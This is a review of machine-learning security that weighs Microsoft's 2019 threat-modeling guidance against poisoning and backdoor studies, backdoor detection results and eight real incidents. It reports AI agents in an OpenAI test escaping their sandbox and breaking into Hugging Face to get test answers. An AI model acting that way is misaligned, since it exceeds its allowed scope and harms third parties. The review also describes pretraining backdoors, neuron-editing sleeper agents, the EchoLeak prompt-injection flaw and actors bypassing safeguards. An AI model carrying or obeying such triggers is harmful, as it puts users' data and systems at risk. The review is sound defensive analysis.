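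Snapshots need a different repair. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would protect 89.5 percent of them from a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. For English Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50 to 90 percent. Both repairs are ordinary engineering, but only the data's publisher can make them. A company that trains on the snapshot can only ask for them or wait a few days and check the corrections itself.

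### About 250 documents

Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in a modern web dataset, so 6.5 percent of its articles is about four documents in every 100,000. Until recently, that would have seemed too few to affect a large language model. Researchers usually expressed the amount an attacker had to write as a percentage of the training data, which implied that attacking a larger dataset would take more writing.

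Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents is a better measure than their percentage of the training data. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on a suitable amount of text, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

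Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behavior partly because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

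The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no difference. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 percent.

Smaller experiments produced similar results. When the team fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

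Souly and colleagues point out most of the result's limits and do not claim to have shown a complete attack. Gibberish is simple to learn, and a more complicated behavior might need more poisoned documents. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the team did not put its pretrained models through the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a product.

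### Why a daily alert would stay silent

A rough calculation shows what 250 documents would do to the daily alert that Marshall and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the average document is 1,000 tokens long, so the largest model's 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, and the team collects them evenly over 100 days. That is 2.6 million documents a day, of which two or three are poisoned. Suppose also that the team counts documents that look odd, and that 1 percent normally do. On a typical day it counts 26,000. Chance alone would make that number vary, with a standard deviation of

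√(2,600,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 160

A common rule is to raise an alert at three standard deviations, which here means 480 extra odd documents in a day. The poison adds two or three a day, and even if all 250 poisoned documents arrived on the same day and looked odd, the increase would be well below the threshold. Real data also varies more than chance alone would suggest, so the team would probably have to set the threshold even higher.

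Counting a narrower category of documents would make poisoning easier to detect. If the team counted only documents that are mostly random characters, and normally found one in 10,000, it would expect 260 a day with a standard deviation of about 16. An extra 250 in one day would then be obvious, although an extra two or three a day still wouldn't be. But the team would need to know what kind of poison to look for.

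The alert makes more sense for small datasets. If 250 of the 10,000 messages used to train a spam filter were poisoned, they would make up 2.5 percent of the data, enough to show up on a simple chart. The 2019 guidance does not distinguish between small and large datasets.

Inspecting each document would also detect this poison better than watching daily totals, because a document that turns into gibberish halfway through is easy to recognize. Poisoned documents written in sensible prose would be harder to spot this way.

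### Getting from a web page into a finished model

Two studies in 2026 tested questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. One tested whether an outsider's text would reach the training data, and the other whether a dangerous backdoor would persist through the rest of training.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and followed simulated comments through a typical cleaning process. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters for language and quality:

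0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A comment aimed at a random page has about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 poisoned pages in, a person would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. The comparison with the 250-document result is loose because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, and the documents Souly and colleagues used were far longer.

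The same method can also rule out routes for poisoning a dataset. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements hardly ever reaches the training data, because crawlers like Common Crawl save the page before the ads load. This helps answer the 2019 question about who can contribute to a dataset. Anonymous commenters can, but advertisers rarely do through these ads, even though the ads appear on millions of pages.

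They then trained small models on comments that favored one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time when poisoned, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean version. Ordinary training on clean instructions then reduced this 19-point gap to under 3 points, but the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect. These results suggest that later training removes most of the poison's effect from larger models.

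Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with a far more dangerous behavior. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request might include.

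The agents got 32 attempts at each prompt, and Hu and colleagues counted a success if any attempt produced the command. The smallest agent succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts, the middle one on 51.9 percent and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on 92.7 percent. The backdoor emerged only after the first stage of clean training, which taught the models the format agents work in. The two later stages barely changed the largest agent's success rate. The agents almost never produced the command on ordinary tasks without the trigger.

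The form of the poison may explain why these two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of document. One imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger, and the other stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical note. With the file-path trigger, the imitated conversations produced the planted behavior in the largest agent on only 3.2 percent of prompts. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are closer to the conversations. A model may unlearn a way of answering more easily than a rule it learned as fact, although the behaviors in the two studies also differed a great deal.

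The amount of poison used is reassuringly large. At 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string planted in text that the agent reads. In single runs, the attack succeeded on 20.0 percent of prompts with the full amount and 1.4 percent with 2,500 documents. These results don't support the claim that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. However, an attacker may not need a high success rate if thousands of people use the agent every day.

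Filtering out half a million documents of sensible prose is difficult, and Hu and colleagues think a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They may be slightly too pessimistic, because all the documents had to teach the same command with the same web address, and a data team could search for addresses that suddenly appear in thousands of unrelated places. They mainly recommend limiting what the agent may do and checking risky commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. The closest advice in the 2019 guidance is to list the actions a product could take that would harm customers.

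### Finding a backdoor in someone else's model

Most companies never see the training data of the language models they use. They download a finished model, and Marshall and colleagues offered no way to test it. Microsoft has since worked on this problem.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduces a scanner for backdoored models. It also cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, so a buyer can't rely on more training to remove one from a suspect model.

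The scanner relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorize the examples that taught it the trigger. According to AI-Radar, giving such a model its own formatting markers as input often makes it leak fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and looks for unusual patterns in how the model processes them. AI-Radar reports a detection rate of about 88 percent, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 13 right.

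AI News notes two practical limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a company uses only through a supplier's online service. It also can't repair a backdoored model, and the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

In November, Microsoft researchers showed that a backdoor can be added to a model without training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) altered fewer than ten neurons that normally contribute almost nothing. Neurons are small computing units, and a model has thousands in each layer. In recorded agent sessions, an altered 8-billion-parameter model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.8 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. A larger model was harder to control. The attack succeeded between 51.0 and 83.7 percent of the time, depending on how many examples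 the researchers used to tune the edit.

The attacker needs write access to the model file, as an insider or someone republishing a modified copy would have, but doesn't touch the training data. A model could therefore be dangerous even if its developers had a perfect answer to every question about data in the 2019 guidance. The guidance's entry on shared pretrained models does cover the threat. An AI coding agent found the weakness on its own in February 2026, so the skill needed for such attacks is probably falling. Microsoft shared the weakness with security teams elsewhere before publishing.

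In its November 10, 2026 post *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, Microsoft emphasized that advanced AI agents can also find the edits. To measure how well, Zeng and colleagues gave two commercial models up to two hours with each of 114 altered and 103 unaltered model files, without a clean original for comparison. They also built a simpler detector that combines five measurements of a model's last layer, and tested it on 35 altered and 31 unaltered files.

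| Method | Altered models flagged | Altered models passed as clean | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

The method reached no decision in the remaining cases. Astra neither flagged nor cleared 99 percent of clean models, so it is useful for identifying suspicious models but doesn't help a team that needs a model cleared before going ahead. Opus 5.5 cleared most clean models, but it also cleared 47 altered ones.

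Most of the detector's alarms would be false if few models had been altered. If a company checked 1,000 downloaded models and 10 had been altered, the detector would flag about 9 of those and about 96 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Someone would have to investigate about 105 models, and the company could still be using the altered model that the detector missed. If fewer than 1 in 100 models were altered, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

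The rates could also drop outside the laboratory. All the altered files were made from three models using the same technique, and the detector was trained on some of them before being tested on others. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on other kinds of edit. An attacker who has read the paper could presumably try to evade the five measurements. The attack figures are similarly limited because they measure what the model would write next in a saved session, not what an altered agent does when it works freely.

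A company with access to the original model has a much better test. If it is supposed to be running an exact copy of an official release, comparing hashes will reveal any change to the file without statistics. Many people instead run compressed or fine-tuned copies, whose hashes will never match the original's. For those, Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing the weights with those of the declared original, because legitimate changes usually affect many neurons slightly, while this attack changes a few neurons a lot. Neither method catches an insider who alters the model before its official release.

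Zeng and colleagues also recommend signed records of a model's origin, much as Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft did in 2021. They want companies to keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach, log its commands and require approval for important ones. Two days after the announcement, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described in another Microsoft post, *Trained to betray*, how poisoned datasets and model files can each lead coding agents to run malicious code. In either case, an agent with few permissions does less damage, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

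### How the 2019 countermeasures hold up

Removing outliers would probably have caught the gibberish, which differs sharply from normal text. It would be much less effective against the plain technical prose that Hu and colleagues used, and they warn that such documents contain little that a filter could detect.

Reject on Negative Impact, which discards a batch of data if it lowers the model's accuracy, fails more clearly. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in that study averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean one. A team using this method would have kept the poisoned data because the score rose slightly. Models with altered neurons solved 37 of 88 tasks in one set of agent tasks, compared with 41 for the original, but each model tried each task only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

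Bagging looks better in theory. If a team divided its data among ten models, each would get about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. An attacker would need roughly ten times as many documents to poison them all. Bagging is reasonable for a spam filter, but it is hard to imagine for a large language model because the team would have to train ten models, each on a tenth of the text, and find some way to take a vote on free-form writing.

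Feature squeezing and adversarial training are mainly defenses against altered inputs, so most of these experiments provide little evidence about how well they work. The pedestrian detector described earlier provides better evidence about adversarial training, which held up well there. Feature squeezing would struggle with the file-path trigger, because simplifying the path would prevent the agent from doing the user's task.

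The advice about recovery is the hardest to apply at a larger scale. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can quarantine bad data and retrain. The futures company can do that in a week. Graf and colleagues point out that fully repairing a language model whose original web text was poisoned may mean training it again from the beginning.

Recording provenance works better than monitoring, provided that the record includes a way to check the content. A list of links with dates shows where the data came from, but it didn't protect anyone from lapsed domains until someone added hashes. Graf and colleagues propose another good use for such records, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. A team can do this without having to identify poisoned comments.

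### Feasible attacks of unknown frequency

These experiments all show that an attack can work under stated conditions, but none of them measures how often anyone tries it. A claim that poisoning is the *greatest* threat requires evidence of both.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed in some way since the dataset's release. The team checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique outside the laboratory.

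This is weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because a good backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and harmless changes to web data are so common that a few thousand malicious ones would be easy to miss. It isn't evidence that the attacks are common either. The experiments therefore justify Marshall and colleagues in taking poisoning seriously, but they can't show whether it deserved to rank first.

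A team still has to decide which precautions to take. Checking the hash of a downloaded model takes almost no effort and is worth doing even if tampering is very rare. Discarding more than half of an old image dataset because its hashes no longer match is harder to justify without some idea of how often people poison such datasets.

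## Incidents in deployed systems

Real incidents give some idea of what attackers do. Eight cases between 2016 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare with the 2019 guidance. In a given case, a review question might have helped a reviewer notice the problem even if the advice behind it would not have prevented the incident. Hindsight also makes the questions look more useful than they are, because a reviewer in a real meeting has 33 entries and doesn't know which one will matter.

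### Data from the public

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. The company took Tay offline within a day because users had gotten it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst posts were the users' own words, which Tay repeated when they told it to. Microsoft apologized and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

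At least four of the 2019 entries fit Tay closely: those on trolling, biased data, public backlash, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on uncurated public content.

The questions' match with Tay proves little, because they were written three years after the incident. It is more useful to ask whether they would have helped the team in 2016. Microsoft's apology suggests that the team had already thought about abuse in general, so a general question might have produced the same incomplete answer. The follow-up question, about how the team would detect and respond to trolling, is better because it doesn't depend on predicting the exact abuse. A good answer could have been as simple as having someone read the first day's posts and giving them the authority to switch the bot off.

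It is also unclear how far Tay was a case of data poisoning. Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft did not retrain a full model after every message, and a bot that repeats a sentence on command hasn't necessarily learned anything from it. The posts Tay repeated on command look more like a precursor to prompt injection, since a stranger's text served as an instruction.

The VirusTotal case is closer to poisoning. People submit suspicious files to VirusTotal, and security companies can then study them. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98 percent alike. The researchers found that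 someone had used a program to generate variants of one original file. Some variants couldn't run but still carried the ransomware family's label.

This resembles the 2019 guidance's example of antivirus software submitted as malware. Asking who could contribute to the data, and what telemetry would show a skew in its quality, would have pointed a reviewer toward the problem. The advice would probably have helped too, because a daily count of samples per family would show a sudden rise, and a rise in reports alerted McAfee. Checking the files before training on them would have helped even more, because a team could discard samples that don't run and group nearly identical ones.

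But this attacker was careless. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest that someone who varied the compile times and spread the submissions over a year would have been much harder to notice. AVID classifies the case as poisoning, but it gives no motive and identifies no model that trained on the samples or made a mistake because of them. The case shows that somebody contaminated a source that people could use to train detectors, but not that the contamination worked.

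### A link that could overwrite Microsoft's models

In July 2020, eight months after Microsoft published the guidance, Microsoft AI researchers posted a link on GitHub for downloading their image recognition models. The link contained a token, which determines which files its holder can reach, what they can do with them and when access expires. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that this token gave access to the whole storage account instead of only the models. Anyone with the link could reach 38 terabytes of private data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

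The token also allowed its holder to delete and overwrite files. The model files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced the models with versions that took over the computers of people who downloaded them. An attacker could also have planted a backdoor in the weights without adding malicious code to the files.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 and reported it to Microsoft, which disabled the token two days later. The token had been set to expire in 2051.

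Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported that anyone had altered a model. A Microsoft spokesperson said in The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but that doesn't rule out a change to the models. According to Wiz, customers have to turn on detailed logging separately for each storage account, and the default metrics go back 93 days at most. That is less than a tenth of the time the link was online. The researchers could have compared the stored models with their own copies, but this would have missed a file that someone had replaced and later restored.

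One of the 2019 questions is whether the team controls the addition, updating and deletion of data entries. Someone who asked the same about the model files might have checked what access the link allowed. But Marshall and colleagues mostly address the reader as a customer worried about a supplier. In this incident Microsoft was the supplier, and none of the 33 entries covers what a team publishes for others to use or who could change it afterward.

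The guidance would have helped the people who downloaded the models even less. If a reviewer had asked how they verified that the supplier was trustworthy, they could reasonably have answered that the supplier was Microsoft. A hash published on the GitHub page would have worked much better. It would have exposed a swapped file, because the token gave control of the storage account but not of the page. Wiz recommends an even simpler precaution, using a separate storage account for anything a team shares with outsiders.

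The guidance is for reviews of products and services, and a research group's download page may never have had one.

### Packages with trusted names

PyTorch is an open-source library that many teams use to build and train models. Besides stable releases, the PyTorch project publishes nightly builds with the latest changes. In December 2022, these builds required a component called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software.

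PyTorch (2022) explained that the standard installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index, so people who used it to install a nightly build on Linux from December 25 to 30 got the impostor package. When a program loaded the package, malicious code collected system settings, the keys that log a user in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them to the attacker. PyTorch renamed the component and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

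In March 2026, an attacker used a different route to carry out a similar attack on LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language model services. The library has been downloaded over 480 million times, according to the security company JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that someone bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. Both versions searched a computer for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, and sent what they found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

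The attacker got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. JFrog found that the build system always fetched the latest version of Trivy without checking its integrity, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases to an access token that leaked through the scanner.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for England's health service, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. The longer period is safer to assume, and the maintainers themselves warn anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM up to 16:00 that day.

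Marshall and colleagues anticipated this kind of attack when they told teams to list their dependencies, but a list of names would not have revealed either problem. For PyTorch, the list would have included torchtriton, the correct name of a real component from a trusted project, without showing where the installer would fetch it from. For LiteLLM, the list would have had to include a scanner that LiteLLM's users never ran themselves. Some of those users didn't know they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

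Taking the newest version available caused trouble at each step. PyTorch's victims wanted the newest build, LiteLLM's build system took the newest scanner, and many of LiteLLM's victims let their installer choose the newest release. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version were unaffected, as were users of its official packaged image, which pins its dependencies. Waiting a week before installing any new package would also have avoided both incidents, but it would have delayed security fixes by a week.

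The 2019 guidance mentions neither precaution, and its advice to follow the SDL includes no specific steps for a data scientist who installs libraries on a laptop.

The question of whether data providers can report a compromise seems more useful after the LiteLLM attack, and it applies to libraries as well as data. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, noted at 13:03 UTC that the owner's account had closed the public discussion of it and that hundreds of bots were spamming the thread. It concluded that the attacker had very likely taken over the author's accounts completely. If so, the attacker also controlled the place where users would look for a warning. A team therefore needs a source of alerts that doesn't depend on the supplier.

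Both attackers were after credentials, and neither project reported altered models or datasets. But stolen cloud credentials might later give someone write access to a victim's training data, and the library's maintainers could not see that happen.

### A dataset that attacked its host

Hugging Face runs a site where people share models and datasets, much like the model zoo in the 2019 guidance. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

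OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately left some safeguards off, and the test environment was supposed to let the models install software packages but not reach the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied the packages and used it to escape the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

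The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in by uploading a dataset built to exploit the code that automatically processes users' datasets on the company's servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's later timeline, which describes two flaws. One let the agents read a server's files, including passwords and other secrets, and the other let them run their own code on it. They then used stolen credentials to move into other internal systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and 13, or roughly 160 an hour.

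Marshall and colleagues came close to describing this incident in 2019. In one of their example attacks, a customer finds a flaw in a common open-source component and uploads crafted training data to compromise the service. They also ask whether customers provide training data directly, how the team secures it, and "What if it's malicious and your service is the target?" Most research on malicious training data is about what a model learns from it, but in this case the data caused harm before anyone trained on it.

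It is unclear whether the guidance would have stopped the attack. Hugging Face's business is accepting files from strangers, so its engineers must have known that some would be hostile. It is harder to limit what an attacker can reach after a file has compromised a server, and the guidance has little advice on this. The server in this attack held secrets that were useful elsewhere. Hugging Face has since closed the two routes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its clusters.

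Many people download models from the site, so it matters whether the agents altered any. Hugging Face said in its first announcement that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and had checked its published software and found it clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

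OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents wrote to public dataset repositories, which they used to pass commands and store stolen data. It also says that they changed a private code repository, but that nobody merged or released the change. None of these accounts describes an altered model or a change to data that other people were using for training.

This is reassuring about the outcome but less so about the security of the site. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorized release doesn't mean the intruder had no write access. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, but an attacker who wanted to plant backdoors might have used similar access very differently.

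Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it said would usually take days. The 2019 guidance includes a question about how a team would recover from malicious use of its service or dependencies. A good answer now has to cover the AI tools the team expects to use for the recovery, which few teams would think to list as a dependency, and whether those tools will work during an incident.

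The instruction in Microsoft's guidance that was relevant to OpenAI was to identify actions a model could take that would harm customers. But most of the questions under it are about outsiders who fool, copy or abuse a model. In this incident, the model was the attacker, and nobody had asked it to break into another company. Shostack's later distinction between threats to a tool and threats the tool creates fits much better.

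### Stolen keys and an email with instructions

In early 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 over conduct similar to the 2019 guidance's example of a partner making deepfakes. According to Microsoft, the group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to get into the Azure OpenAI service. The group then bypassed the service's safeguards and sold access to others, with instructions for making illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities.

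The 2019 question about façades describes this well. Marshall and colleagues recommended disabling the offender's account, but that fits less well because Storm-2139 was using the accounts of paying customers. Disabling such an account also cuts off the victim, and a list of everyone with authorized access would have contained only legitimate names.

Strong mutual authentication, which Marshall and colleagues recommend in the same entry, would have been more useful. It requires the service and the caller to each prove their identity. If a customer's computer had to present a certificate as well as a key, someone who found only the key could not use it. However, this would create extra work for every honest customer. Monitoring each customer's normal use would be easier on them, and might reveal that an account previously used only to summarize documents had started producing images at night.

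EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has no real counterpart in the 2019 questions. Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's email and documents to answer questions. The security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in June 2025. An outside attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions and pass internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

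Several questions in the 2019 list almost apply to EchoLeak. One is whether the model can output sensitive data, but its follow-up is whether the team obtained that data with permission, and the related attacks recover training data. The information at risk was in the employee's own files and had never been part of the training data. The question about well-formed input would not have helped with free text.

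Reviewers would probably have had the best chance of finding the flaw through the question about whether the model outputs only what it needs to achieve its goal. A persistent reviewer might have asked why an answer to an employee should be able to send anything to an outside web address. Blocking that would have stopped data from leaving even if the model still followed the email's instructions. But finding the flaw this way would have taken some luck, since nothing in the list suggests that text can act as a command. Microsoft now explicitly tells teams to treat all external input as untrusted and to isolate it from the system's instructions.

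### Attacks on software and attacks on learning

The eight cases mostly support the judgment of Marshall and colleagues that ordinary software is easier to attack than the learning itself.

| Case | Way in | Reported change to a model or dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Messages from the public | Abusive output; unclear how much the bot learned |
| VirusTotal | Files from the public | Contaminated samples; no affected model named |
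| Microsoft's storage link | Excessive permissions | None |
| PyTorch | Package with a copied name | None |
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials | None |
| Hugging Face | Flaws in code that processes datasets | Agents wrote to datasets; no altered model |
| Storm-2139 | Customers' exposed credentials | None |
| EchoLeak | Text in an email | None |

Five of the eight incidents began with an ordinary security failure, and the other three began with something the system learned from or read. Credentials were involved in all five security failures, either as the way in or as something the attacker could steal. None of the 33 entries covers where a team keeps its keys and passwords or what each one opens. Leaving this out was reasonable because the SDL covers it, but a data scientist who reads only the 2019 document will miss the most common problem in these cases.

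Trend Micro also reports that attackers increasingly target the infrastructure beneath AI models. The company sells protection for that infrastructure. Part of its evidence is a count of 1,453 exposed models in registries, which have not necessarily been attacked.

The low effort these attacks require partly supports the 2019 statement. Uploading a package under someone else's name takes little skill. Anyone who found Microsoft's storage link could have replaced finished models directly, without working out how many poisoned documents to write. Attacking ordinary software can therefore be the quickest way to reach the model, much as Bitton and colleagues found when they traced an attack from a web server to the training data.

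Tay's users needed only a Twitter account, and an attacker using EchoLeak needed only to send an email, although finding the flaw took expert work. By comparison, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions over several days. EchoLeak doesn't strictly contradict Marshall and colleagues, because the attacker changes nothing the model has learned, but it does limit what follows from their statement. A company could secure every layer of software beneath its assistant and still lose confidential documents because the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

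These eight cases are too few and too varied to estimate a rate for any kind of attack. Two of them, the storage link and EchoLeak, were weaknesses that researchers reported, with no known attacker. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems that also includes the VirusTotal case, labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The 2019 guidance lacks this useful distinction.

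The count probably also overrepresents ordinary failures because they are easier to notice. Anyone can download a malicious package from a public index, see when it was uploaded, and inspect it, but a poisoned record may look exactly like a clean one. McAfee noticed the ransomware samples because someone had submitted so many at once. Successful poisoning may never be reported, so the absence of altered models from most of the table is weak evidence that nobody alters them.

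Companies also decide what to disclose and when. Hugging Face published its first account within days, before it knew whose models had attacked it, and revised the details as it learned more. The public learned about Microsoft's storage link almost three months after Wiz reported it. Outsiders rarely get to check such accounts, but the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

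The published accounts of these incidents also leave out whether anyone had made a threat model beforehand. A team may never have asked the relevant question, or it may have asked, got a good answer and not acted on it. The first would be a reason to improve the guidance or promote it better, but a list of questions can't fix the second.

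## Surveys, interviews and trials with practitioners

Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether security engineers and data scientists find more threats with the 2019 guidance than without it. The best evidence comes from a trial of STRIDE and from surveys and interviews with people who build machine learning systems. Researchers gathered most of it before 2024, so it describes the years just after the guidance's release better than it describes 2026.

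### How many threats students found with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) measured how well 57 final-year master's students in computer science could use STRIDE. The students worked in teams of three to five on an online publishing system for newspapers. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. This was more preparation than most practitioners at Microsoft got, who had at most two hours of training in threat modeling according to one report. The students also had a catalog that broke each STRIDE category down into specific attacks.

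Two experts compared each team's report with the threats in the catalog that applied to the system. In the third year of the study, the system already had login and permission checks, and only one expert marked the reports.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Correct threats found per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
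| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The hourly rate includes time spent drawing the system but not writing up the threats. At the higher rate, four people in a two-hour meeting would find about 14 threats, while the average team in the first two years had about 60 to find.

Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Most students thought the method was easy or normal in difficulty, and they didn't realize how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more correct ones. A team that has worked through all 33 of Microsoft's entries could easily be overconfident in the same way.

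These numbers come from students working on a single system, and there was no comparison group working without STRIDE. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalog. A student who thought of a threat the catalog lacked, as a reviewer of a machine learning system might, would have gotten no credit.

Later researchers compared versions of STRIDE with each other, for example in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared ordinary STRIDE with a variant in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but twice as many high-priority ones with the variant. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. A trial of the 2019 guidance would therefore have to consider both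 the number and the severity of the threats each team found.

### Trials of methods made for AI

The closest equivalent for an AI-specific method is an experiment that von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues reported in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024). They pointed out that Mauri and Damiani had tested their version of STRIDE on one case, without users. Their own tool has 72 diagram symbols for parts of an AI system, such as data and models, and looks up known threats for each symbol a user places on the diagram.

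Participants used the tool to recreate a threat model that security and data science experts had made for a healthcare platform, and the experts then assessed the results. Von der Assen and colleagues report that the participants found the tool usable and that it helped them identify threats. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the experts' model was complete. The study compared the participants' work with the experts', so it doesn't show whether the participants would have done better or worse with Microsoft's questions.

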